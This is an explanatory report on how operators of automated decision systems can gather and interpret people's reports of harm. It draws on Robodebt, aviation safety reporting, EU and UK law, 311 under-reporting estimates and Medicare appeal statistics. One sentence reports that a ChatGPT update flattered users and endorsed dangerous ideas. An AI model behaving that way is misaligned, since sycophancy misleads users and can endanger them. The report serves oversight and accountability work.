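# How automated governance systems can collect, weigh and verify human reports of harm

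## Why an automated system needs reports from the people it affects

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps to make, decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, gets a loan, keeps an online account or owes the state money. The operator is the organization that runs the system, such as a government department, a bank or a social media company. When a decision goes wrong, the person it affects often knows before the operator does. A report is a person's statement that an automated decision harmed them or someone else. It may be a complaint, an appeal, a tip or a survey answer, and the person who makes it is the reporter.

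### What an operator's records contain

Most automated governance systems record their inputs, the facts about a person as the software received them, and their outputs, the decisions that followed. Some operators also store later outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid. An auditor can use these records to check, for instance, whether the software applied its rule as written and gave the same answer to identical cases. The auditor needs other evidence to establish whether the inputs are accurate or whether the rule does what the law requires.

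The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a system that assessed sick people for a state-provided caregiver. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none because the person was an amputee. The entry was valid and the software processed it correctly, so someone checking the file later would have had no reason to question it. Software of this kind accepts only the evidence it has fields for. This also limits objections, since an applicant can tell a loan officer about a mistake in a credit file, but a loan website may have no place to report it.

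Outcomes are only limited help in judging a system's decisions, because the decisions themselves produce many of them. If an agency demands a debt and a frightened person pays, the records show a successful recovery, even if the person owed nothing. If a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Silence is the hardest outcome to interpret, because a person who doesn't contest a decision may agree with it, may never have received the letter, or may have given up.

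### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, that pursued people for welfare overpayments, many of which had never happened. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined its history.

The department had for years compared tax records with the incomes that benefit recipients declared. Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 mismatched files a year, choosing those most likely to show a large overpayment. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt the department instead asked the person to explain the mismatch online. If the person did not give a satisfactory explanation, the software spread the total income the employer had reported evenly over the period the employer had named, compared the result with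 what the person had declared for each fortnight, and raised a debt. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

The Commission reported that the government eventually refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The Federal Court's figures are slightly higher. Justice Beach (2026) wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people.

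The fault was in a step called income averaging. Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earn each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in a year by working 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, and earns nothing in the other 13. Averaging divides the A$26,000 by 26, giving A$1,000 for every fortnight. To see how this affects a benefit, consider a simplified one that pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200.

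| | Income earned and declared | Income after averaging | Benefit paid | Benefit due on averaged income | Apparent overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 13 fortnights with work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$100 | none |
| Each of 13 fortnights without work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$100 | A$400 |

Thirteen apparent overpayments of A$400 add up to a debt of A$5,200, before the 10 per cent penalty that the scheme could add, but the person owes nothing. The employer's total of A$26,000 is correct, and so are the person's declarations and the division of the total into 26 fortnights of A$1,000. Only the assumption of steady earnings is false, and the person who got the letter is the only one sure to know that.

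That assumption was false for many people. Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat for almost 40 years on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, said in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the department's own data showed steady fortnightly earnings for only 7 per cent of its clients. Whiteford, an expert witness for the Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that the assumption was especially likely to be wrong for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

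When people did not respond, the software averaged their incomes by default. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, and many of the later letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. Others logged in, saw a correct annual total and confirmed it, without being warned that this would trigger averaging. According to the Commission, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017, which was 76 per cent of everyone who had gone through the online process.

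### What people told the department

Complaints came quickly. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media filled with accounts of demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister and identified the central fault, the use of averages in place of actual fortnightly income. It also raised the penalties, the failing website and the debt collectors who arrived without warning. The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

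Individuals had a harder time being heard. The department had left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to push people online. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts evidence that Centrelink, the department's welfare service, refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements. The letters could concern earnings from five years earlier, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

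The records, meanwhile, reassured officials. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme's business rules with considerable input from the department's staff. His April 2017 report concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available to it, and the software had indeed calculated correctly from that information. In 2019 the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, went further and claimed that 99.2 per cent of the debts were correct. The Commission's passage on the claim, reprinted on the blog North Coast Voices, shows Robert explaining the figure in different ways, once by reference to the cases in which recipients had no explanation to offer. Counting that way treats a debt as correct whenever the recipient doesn't answer the letter.

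Few people got as far as the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could re-examine the evidence and replace the department's decision. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the tribunal had received 106 applications about the online scheme by the end of February 2017. Carney later estimated that it dealt with 0.05 per cent of the false debts.

The few recipients who went to the tribunal often won. In March 2017 Carney, then still a tribunal member, gave the first of five rulings that debts based on averaging were unlawful. According to The New Daily (2023), the reasoning was that recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt, and that averaging lacked both sufficient evidence and "simple mathematics". The Canberra Times reported that the Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt because the department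 had calculated it by averaging. Another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering the legal provisions that might forbid it. The minister Bill Shorten put the first figure at 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. On either count the department lost close to four in five of these cases.

The tribunal rejected the rule itself, and the same rule was used in every file, so its objection also applies to people who did not appeal. A high loss rate among those who appealed proves little about everyone else on its own, because people who appeal are not a random sample.

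The wins failed to stop the scheme because the department treated each as the end of one case. It followed the tribunal's direction for that person, obtained other evidence and carried on averaging for everyone else. It disagreed with the rulings but did not appeal. The tribunal's lower tier did not publish its decisions, but an appeal would have gone to the upper tier and made the findings public. The rulings did not circulate widely even inside the department. The official who ran its internal reviews admitted to the Commission that she had never read a key ruling from 2017, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

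The pattern held in court at first. When a recipient named Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it to nil, which left the judges nothing to decide. A second challenge, by a recipient named Amato, and advice from the government's Solicitor-General ended the practice in November 2019. The government settled a class action for A$112 million in November 2020, on the day set for trial, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved up to A$475 million more in compensation. According to The New Daily (2026), about 125,000 registered claimants will share it.

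Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the first letter went out, that averaging might not fit the law, so the department already had some reason to doubt the method. The complaints added evidence that the feared errors were happening, as well as evidence of who was affected and which step of the calculation was responsible. They were correct and early, but nobody with the power to change the rule had to act on them.

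### Three uses of a report

A student might write to the department, "I had no job from July to December, so this debt is wrong." The student is requesting a remedy, to have the debt cancelled and any money returned, and the operator must decide what to do for this one person.

The student's letter may also point to a fault in the system. For this purpose, whether other people describe the same problem matters more than whether the student is right in every detail. Forty letters saying that the software counted idle months as working months are a reason to examine the averaging rule, even if several of the writers do owe something.

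The letter is also evidence in a dispute. Unlike the software, the student was there, so the statement bears on whether the student worked in those months, as a payslip or an employer's record would. How much weight it should get and who has to prove what are separate questions.

An operator can serve one of these uses and defeat another. Cancelling Masterton's debt gave her a remedy but ended her case's use as a warning about the system. Appeals in Australian administrative law were meant to serve both purposes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes former chief justice Gerard Brennan's view that tribunal review exists to improve the original decisions as well as to give justice in individual cases. It also quotes the finding of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme that the two departments involved had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions,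 identifying their legal principles and raising the significant ones with senior officers. The Commission recommended creating such a system and publishing important first-tier rulings.

### Three degrees of automation

The importance of reports depends on how much the software does. At the lowest level of automation, the software only advises. In Australia's older data matching, the computer flagged a file, and an officer who could telephone the person made the decision. The officer's questions gave the person a chance to correct mistakes.

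At the next degree, software decides. Robodebt removed the officer from most cases, so people lost the conversation in which they might have mentioned being out of work until Christmas. A system can belong in this category even when a human is present. *The Harm That Data Do*, Redden's article in Scientific American, describes how nurses in Arkansas once set the weekly hours of home care for disabled people. After a change, nurses helped people fill in a questionnaire and an algorithm set the hours, so telling a nurse that the hours were too few no longer changed them. Seven people sued, six of whom had lost more than 30 per cent of their care.

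At the highest degree, software also judges complaints about its own decisions. Suppose the student's letter goes to a program that holds the same annual total and the same rule. It divides A$26,000 by 26 again, confirms the debt and closes the complaint. The operator now has two matching records, and the second looks like an independent check although it only repeats the first calculation. A human reviewer can make the same mistake but can also notice a fact that the form has no field for. In this report, systems at the two higher degrees count as AI-run, even if the software only does simple arithmetic, because little or no human judgment goes into each case.

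### A benefits agency with known errors

Operators seldom know how often they are wrong, so this example uses an invented benefits agency. Its software makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which leaves 2,000 wrong decisions and 98,000 right ones. The 2 per cent is the base rate, which is the share of all decisions that are wrong or harmful before anyone considers a report.

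The agency could look for errors without relying on reports by checking files at random. At a 2 per cent error rate, it would find two wrong decisions in 100 files on average, and none about 13 per cent of the time (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). The checkers would have to gather fresh facts about each person, because rereading the files would only repeat the Ombudsman's 2017 exercise. Random checks would also catch errors in claimants' favour, which claimants have little reason to report.

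Random checks are poor at finding a fault that affects a small group. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2,000 wrong, 50 of them because one rule mishandles people with two part-time jobs. Even a large random check of 1,000 files would miss all 50 about 60 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the time it would find at most one, which would look like an accident. If only five of the 50 people complain, the agency has five cases with the same cause. But it will receive those complaints only if the five can find out where to send them, and it will have to pick them out from others, including some from people whose decisions were right.

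## Setting up a channel that people can find and use

The five people with two part-time jobs need an address to send reports to, they need to know that there is something to object to, and they need to be able to say which decision they mean. The channel's designers therefore have to decide, based on its purpose, who may use it, who receives the reports, what to ask reporters and how much reporters must reveal about themselves.

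### Aggregated individual reporting

Nobody with power over Robodebt was required to add up the complaints about it. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a channel designed to do this. They define it as one where people who deal with a particular automated system report experiences they believe were harmful, and one organisation combines the reports over time to evaluate that system. They first published the proposal in June 2025 and revised it a year later.

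The proposal has three components. First, individuals submit reports, each about a specific experience with the system. Second, the organisation running the channel, which Dai and colleagues call the mechanism administrator, interprets the reports together and continues to as new ones arrive. Third, some findings lead to action. In one of their examples, a hospital collects clinicians' notes on a product that writes up medical appointments, along with the product's text and the clinicians' corrections. If the notes show that the product tends to garble medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital tells the developer and warns its clinicians.

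This differs from the catalogues of AI accidents that several organisations keep, such as the AI Incident Database. An entry in a catalogue is typically a news event, and it may concern any AI system anywhere. Dai and colleagues mention an entry about police in New Orleans using facial recognition software that the city had banned. The entry documents a misuse of the software but contains little information about how the software behaves. Counting such entries shows roughly how many news events of each type occurred. A catalogue built from news will also miss harms too small or too dull to be reported, probably including a benefits rule that mishandles 50 people.

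Complaints about a single product can also go to waste if staff only answer them one by one. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond, and academics have since found troubling patterns in the same complaints. Staff at the US reporting system for vaccine side effects instead look for side effects that are reported more often than expected, so no single report has to prove that a vaccine caused harm.

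The evidence for the proposal is still mostly indirect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after users began complaining online that the chatbot flattered them and endorsed dangerous ideas. The company had missed the fault, so the case supports the claim that users notice things developers don't. But the examples were funny or alarming enough to spread on social media, and most faults are not. Dai and colleagues knew of no AI system with a public channel that met their definition and was in mainstream use.

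### Who may report, and to whom

The affected person usually knows the facts best but may be ill, afraid of the agency or unaware that anything went wrong, so there is a good case for also accepting reports from relatives, lawyers and welfare organisations. Organisations with many clients can spot a repeated fault before any one client could, as the Australian Council of Social Service did with income averaging. Staff can see changes to the software that claimants never hear about. Opening the channel to everyone lets all these people report, but it also brings in more second-hand accounts.

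Letting third parties report problems is less risky if the agency separates warnings about faults from requests to change a decision. Anyone may give a warning, but only the affected person, or someone with authority to act for them, may request a change. A neighbour can then report that the agency's letters are unreadable without gaining access to anybody's file.

Choosing who should receive the reports is harder. An operator that collects reports about its own system knows when the software changed, can look up the file and can correct the mistake. But it can also define the channel's scope so narrowly that awkward reports fall outside it, or ignore what it finds. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe a similar weakness in companies' audits of their own algorithms, which tend to focus on the concerns of regulators and customers. Companies that make policing software,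 for instance, pay more attention to the police who use it than to the residents the police watch.

An outside organisation can publicise a problem or sue, but it sees only what reporters send and can't correct a decision itself. It may also run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped couriers check their pay, no longer exists. A regulator can demand records, but only within its legal remit.

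A sensible arrangement for the benefits agency would be a single place to report harm. The claimant reports once, the agency deals with the decision, and an independent body receives a copy with the name removed, so that the agency is not the only one counting reports. This costs more than running one mailbox and creates a second store of sensitive information, but it saves claimants from working out which office is responsible, which is hard for them to do.

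### Named, confidential or anonymous

An agency has to know who someone is to recalculate their benefit, so a request for a remedy needs a name. A warning about a fault can be anonymous, which someone who depends on the agency for next month's rent may prefer.

Full anonymity makes it hard to ask a follow-up question, though software can reduce the problem. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, launched a whistleblower tool in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Employees, contractors and others with a professional connection to an AI provider can use it. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the tool includes a secure inbox where they can answer questions and follow progress while staying anonymous. By contrast, companies that build on another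 firm's AI model must give their names when they complain about that firm. The Commission keeps the file for 10 years after closing it, and the firm can read it to defend itself.

In a confidential channel, the recipient knows who the reporter is but does not tell the operator. The longest-running example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, one of the models that Dai and colleagues cite. The system originated with a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

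The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and punishes pilots, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to it, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member fills in a form describing what happened and writes their name and telephone number on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the report, ring the reporter if something is unclear, then send the strip back and remove other identifying details. After that, even NASA cannot identify the reporter. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards and puts many of the anonymised reports in a public database.

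In return, FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it waives the penalty for someone who reported it within 10 days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person meets a few other conditions, such as a clean record over the previous five years. Reporters can use the returned strip to prove when they reported. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

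A benefits agency could copy some of this. An intake unit outside its fraud and debt departments could hold the names, question the reporter and pass on only the description of the fault. The agency could promise not to open a fraud investigation because of what someone wrote in a report. Other parts transfer badly. Pilots are trained professionals who can name the aircraft, the airport and the procedure, and protection from a penalty gives them a reason to report. A claimant has no licence to protect and mostly wants the agency to correct the amount. Individual remedies like that aren't possible under NASA's method once the strip identifying the reporter has been returned. So the agency would need a confidential route for warnings and a separate route for remedies, where claimants give their names. It could also record answers in a way that gives reporters deniability.

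### What to ask

Fixed questions are quick to answer and easy to count, but they capture only what the designer thought of. The Robodebt website asked people to confirm an annual income total. A text box where they could write "I only worked until December" would have exposed the error.

Free text has its own problems, and they have grown now that people can have a chatbot write their complaint. Business AM's *AI-klachten overbelasten Belgische klanten- en ombudsdiensten* (October 2026) reported that Belgian complaint offices were struggling with AI-written complaints full of irrelevant legal jargon. The Flemish Ombudsman was developing a tool to guide people towards short, neutral and factual complaints. This guidance should help as long as it doesn't steer people into the agency's own categories. One way to avoid that is to ask the open question first ("What is wrong with this decision,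 and how do you know?") and show any list of categories afterwards.

The remaining questions should tie the report to one system and one decision. For the benefits agency, a short list would do.

| What to collect | Why |
|---|---|
| The reference code printed on the decision letter | Lets the agency find the exact decision, the inputs, the rule and the version of the software |
| The date of the letter, if the code is missing | Narrows the search, and shows whether the decision came before or after a software change |
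| What the reporter believes is wrong | Points to the input or rule to check |
| What happened as a result | Shows urgency, for example an eviction notice |
| Whether the reporter is the affected person | Decides whether the agency may reopen the case |
| How to reach the reporter, and who may see the name | Allows questions without exposing the person |

The code helps a clerk connect related complaints. Suppose the five people with two part-time jobs write five different letters, and none of them mentions having two jobs because none of them knows that it matters. With the codes, a clerk can pull up the five files and see that each lists two employers. Without them, the clerk has to match names and dates by hand and may never compare the letters. Claimants only have to copy a code, without working out what is wrong with the software.

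An outside organisation can't look up the agency's codes, so the letter should also give the system's public name and version in plain words. Vaccine reports similarly name the manufacturer and, where possible, the batch.

### What the law requires in December 2026

A government can order its agencies to tell people about automated decisions without giving anyone the power to insist on being told. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) calls the order an agency duty and the power an affected-person right. North Carolina has only the duty, since its framework for the state's own AI directs agencies to notify people whom a system may affect but expressly creates no enforceable right. Such duties can disappear quickly. A 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to give notice of AI use and let people opt out, but its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements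 while keeping appeals and human oversight.

The main European, British and Californian rules differ a good deal in what a reporter can insist on.

| Law | What a person can insist on | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Lodging a complaint that someone has broken the Act, but no ruling on their own case | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system | 2 August 2026, but with little effect before 2 December 2027 |
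| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Protection from retaliation, for people who learned of a breach through their work | 2 August 2026 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Freedom from fully automated decisions with serious effects, or safeguards where the law allows them | May 2018 |
| EU Digital Services Act | An answer to a notice of illegal content, and a free appeal against a larger platform's decision | February 2024 |
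| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information, a human review and a chance to contest the decision; an answer to a data complaint | 5 February 2026; 19 June 2026 for complaints |
| California SB 53 | Nothing beyond the use of a channel that the state must provide | 1 January 2026 |

The complaint route in Article 85 of the AI Act is open to the widest group. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices AI products, whether or not the system affected them. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision. It doesn't have to decide whether a claimant received the right benefit, and a wrong benefit decision is not in itself a breach of the Act.

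Article 86 is closer to what a claimant needs, because it entitles the affected person to an explanation from the organisation that used the system, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for judging eligibility for public benefits. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, left Articles 85 to 87 unchanged but postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Until then Article 86 has almost nothing to apply to. Systems already in use on that date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

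Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the AI Act, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR would more likely have applied, because it covers any fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, however simple the arithmetic. The article permits such decisions if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises them. In the first two cases the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, as it usually would for benefits, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

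The word "solely" weakens the rule, because an operator may argue that an employee took part in the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Unlike Article 85, the GDPR also lets a person go to court if the data protection authority does not handle a complaint or does not update them on it within three months. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so a designer should check the current text.

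The Digital Services Act covers only online services, so it does not help a benefits claimant, but it has the most complete procedure of the group. Anyone can notify a hosting service of illegal content by giving the content's exact location and explaining why it is illegal, and the service must reply with a decision. When a service removes a post, it must tell the user why, whether it used automated means and how to object. The user then has at least six months to appeal to the platform for free, and the platform must not decide the appeal by automated means alone. After that, the user can go to court or to a certified dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from the appeal duties. The Act phrases most of this as duties of the service, but users can invoke those duties themselves, so the Act belongs with the enforceable rights.

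Britain used to have the same Article 22 as the EU. The 2025 Act replaced it with a general permission for fully automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes significant decisions this way must tell people about them and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Organisations must also make it easy to complain about their use of personal data, for instance with an online form, and must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days. People can complain to the data protection regulator if an organisation fails to meet these duties, and can go to court over breaches of their data rights.

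California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public about "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced AI models, such as a death caused by loss of control over a model. A harm on the scale of a miscalculated benefit does not qualify. People who report an incident have no right under the law to an answer or a remedy.

### How channels fail at the door

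People can't use any of these rights if they don't know that software made the decision. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them, but the amendment postponed that duty too. A benefits agency can tell them now by adding a sentence to the letter, next to the reference code and the address for objections. It should also accept a report that says only "this letter is wrong", and find out for itself whether software or a clerk made the mistake.

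A second obstacle is that many systems have no public name. A claimant may know only that "the computer" refused the claim, while the agency's staff call the software by a project name and the supplier sells it under another. Public registers of government algorithms can help if the name in the register matches the one on the claimant's refusal letter. The AI Act provides for an EU database in which public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use, although police and migration entries will not be public. Providers who conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk must still register it, although the 2026 amendment reduced the details they must provide.

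A register may make AI systems visible without giving claimants a way to contest anything. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study that describes Canada's federal AI register this way. They suggest four questions for any such instrument: who is affected, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain and who has authority to correct the problem. An entry that answers only the first two mainly helps the government keep track of its own software. Adding a complaints address and the name of the responsible office would take little work.

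Sometimes people have no listed contact point for their complaints. EU countries had to designate their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a national contact point for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those designations still awaited final adoption. The AI Office has its own form, but the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only complaints about systems that the Office alone supervises. These are mainly AI systems that run on their own developer's general-purpose model and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Complaints about most other systems should go to a national authority. The Office can forward a misdirected complaint if the complainant agrees, but it does not promise to.

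Even a well-known channel can fail if nobody answers it. On 9 October, The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'* (2026) reported a joint warning by 28 Belgian ombudsman services that automated systems were shutting people out and that many gave up asserting their rights. People who look for a phone number to escape a web form often end up back at the form. Luc Tuerlinckx, the telecom ombudsman, said callers were "regularly trapped in an endless AI loop" and never reached a person. According to the federal ombudsman, David Baele, this also happens to highly educated people who are comfortable online, so teaching digital skills won't be enough.

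The services received more than 117,000 questions and complaints in 2025, nearly 10,000 more than the year before. Those figures cover every kind of dispute, so they can't show how much of the rise is due to automation. The ombudsmen's accounts of the loop are better evidence because they describe a specific fault that a designer can test for by calling the number.

Offering only an online form excludes many people. The Brussels Times' *Belgium's Modernisation Minister wants to boost digital inclusion* (2026) cites a survey-based barometer that classed 39 per cent of Belgians aged 16 to 74 as digitally vulnerable in 2025, and 81 per cent of those aged 75 to 89. If the lower figure held for the benefits agency's claimants and none of the vulnerable ones managed the form, the agency could expect about three reports from the people with two part-time jobs instead of five. The loss might be smaller,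 because some would get help from a relative, or larger, because people who need benefits may well find online forms harder than the average Belgian does.

Since the start of 2026, Belgian law has required federal departments to offer a telephone line, a postal address and a physical counter. That is a reasonable minimum for any agency whose decisions affect people's income, as long as a person with access to the files answers the telephone. Even so, Baele fears that budget cuts will further reduce human contact. The ombudsmen don't know how many people gave up before reaching them.

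## Hearing from people who do not report

Like the Belgian ombudsmen, any organisation that counts complaints is missing the people who gave up. The number of true reports, meaning reports from people whom a decision really harmed, is the product of three numbers:

true reports = people affected × harm rate × reporting rate

The harm rate is the base rate, counted in people instead of decisions. The reporting rate is the share of harmed people who report the harm. If 10 per cent of the people harmed by the benefits agency's 2,000 wrong decisions report them, the agency receives 200 true reports. It would also receive 200 if it got 0.5 per cent of its decisions wrong and 40 per cent of the people harmed reported it, or if it got 10 per cent wrong and 2 per cent of them did. An official who knows only the 200 can't tell whether the agency made 500 wrong decisions or 10,000.

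Trends are just as ambiguous. If the count falls to 100 in the year after the agency closes its telephone line, the software may have improved, or people may have found it harder to complain. Comparisons between places or groups have the same weakness, which makes it harder to test whether a system harms some groups more than others. To interpret a count, the agency needs separate evidence about either the harm rate or the reporting rate.

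### What duplicate reports reveal

New York's 311 service receives more than 3 million reports a year from residents about fallen trees, potholes and similar problems. If a neighbourhood sends few reports about trees, it may have few damaged trees or few people who call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that a list of distinct incidents isn't enough to tell which. They use duplicate reports to separate the two explanations. A second call about the same fallen tree adds no information about the tree, but it is evidence of how readily people nearby report one.

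Their method assumes that once a problem exists, reports of it arrive independently and at random, at some steady average pace. Nobody knows when the tree fell, so the clock starts at the first report, which establishes that the problem exists. It stops when the city inspects the tree or starts work on it, or after a fixed limit, 100 days in the main analysis. The researchers count only the reports that arrive while the clock is running, and leave out the first. The estimate is then a simple division:

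pace of reporting = duplicate reports ÷ total days on the clock

Suppose the city inspects each of 20 fallen trees five days after the first report, for a total of 100 incident-days. If residents send 30 further reports in that time, the rate is 0.3 reports per tree per day. Under the model's assumptions, the average wait for the first report equals the average wait between later ones, so a tree lies there for an average of about 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3 days before anyone reports it, a delay the city could not have observed directly.

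We can also use the pace to estimate the share of problems that nobody reports. If the pace is 0.3 a day and a problem disappears by itself after five days, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−0.3 × 5), or about 22 per cent. In a neighbourhood with a pace of 0.1 a day, it is about 61 per cent.

The choice of stopping time can bias the estimate. If counting always stopped just before the second report, the count would be zero however keen residents were to report. A city may also inspect sooner when reports pile up, so the reports themselves can affect the stopping time. Liu and colleagues show that the estimate remains valid as long as the stopping time depends only on reports that have already arrived.

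They applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, after removing repeat calls by the same person. The estimated delay before the first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For roots damaging a pavement or sewer, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. The gap was wider between smaller areas. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems about three times as fast as residents of Queens.

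Reporting was faster in areas with more graduates, higher incomes and a larger share of white residents. It was also faster in densely populated areas, where more people walk past a given tree, but controlling for density barely changed the other associations. Chicago had large gaps between neighbourhoods too, but some of the demographic associations differed from New York's. A city therefore can't simply apply another city's correction.

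The differences between neighbourhoods are more reliable than the exact number of days. The model assumes that reports arrive at a steady pace, which matches the data imperfectly, and fitting it required treating about two-thirds of incidents as attracting no duplicate reports. But Liu and colleagues did check their estimates against storm damage, whose date is roughly known. The city's parks department was considering several responses, including sending inspectors to areas where people report slowly, without waiting for reports.

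A benefits agency can't use this method to find its wrong decisions, because a wrong decision usually has one victim and no other witnesses. If that person says nothing, there is no first report, and if they write twice, the second letter is not independent of the first. The agency could treat a faulty rule as the incident and letters from different victims as the duplicates. That would show how quickly reports of the fault arrive, but the rate would depend on both how many people the rule harms and how willing each one is to write, so the agency still couldn't separate the two. Victims may also talk to each other, in which case their reports would not be independent.

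### What appeals reveal

Harms that only one person can see need a different kind of evidence, most commonly appeals. Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, has unusually good figures on appeals. Its insurers require doctors to ask permission before providing many costly services, a step called prior authorization, and AI now helps review the requests.

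*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the latest complete figures. Insurers ruled on 52.8 million requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7 per cent). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials.

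A critic who concluded that about 80 per cent of all denials were wrong would be guessing about the people who never appealed. So would an insurer who concluded that more than 90 per cent were right because nobody overturned them. The Australian minister made the same guess as the insurer when he counted unanswered debt letters as correct debts.

| Denials in 2024 | Share of all denials | Approximate number | Wrong? |
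|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 9.3% | 380,000 | Yes |
| Appealed and upheld | 2.2% | 90,000 | No |
| Never appealed | 88.5% | 3.6 million | Unknown |

The appeals alone show only that between 9.3 and 97.8 per cent of denials were wrong. The lower figure assumes that every denial nobody appealed was right. The upper figure assumes that all of these, 88.5 per cent of denials, were wrong. As a share of all 52.8 million decisions, wrong denials made up between 0.7 and 7.6 per cent.

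Even these bounds assume that appeals are decided correctly. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has since supplied a missing document, so the original denial may have been reasonable. Insurers can also wrongly uphold denials, and some may reverse them more readily than others. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to review the case more carefully on appeal.

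KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer but less useful figures, covering the largest insurers in 2025. In Medicare Advantage, these insurers denied 12 per cent of standard requests and reversed 67 per cent of the denials that people appealed. A federal rule requires insurers to publish these percentages but not the number of appeals they received, so nobody can calculate the bounds from them. The 2025 figures also leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so the drop in the reversal rate from 80.7 to 67 per cent may not be a real change.

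When few people appeal, a high success rate doesn't much narrow the possible range for the share of all denials that would be reversed. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. If every denial had been appealed, the share reversed could have been anywhere from 17 to 99 per cent. The inspector general was still right to worry about the denials that nobody appealed, because a 95 per cent reversal rate suggests a serious fault in the initial reviews.

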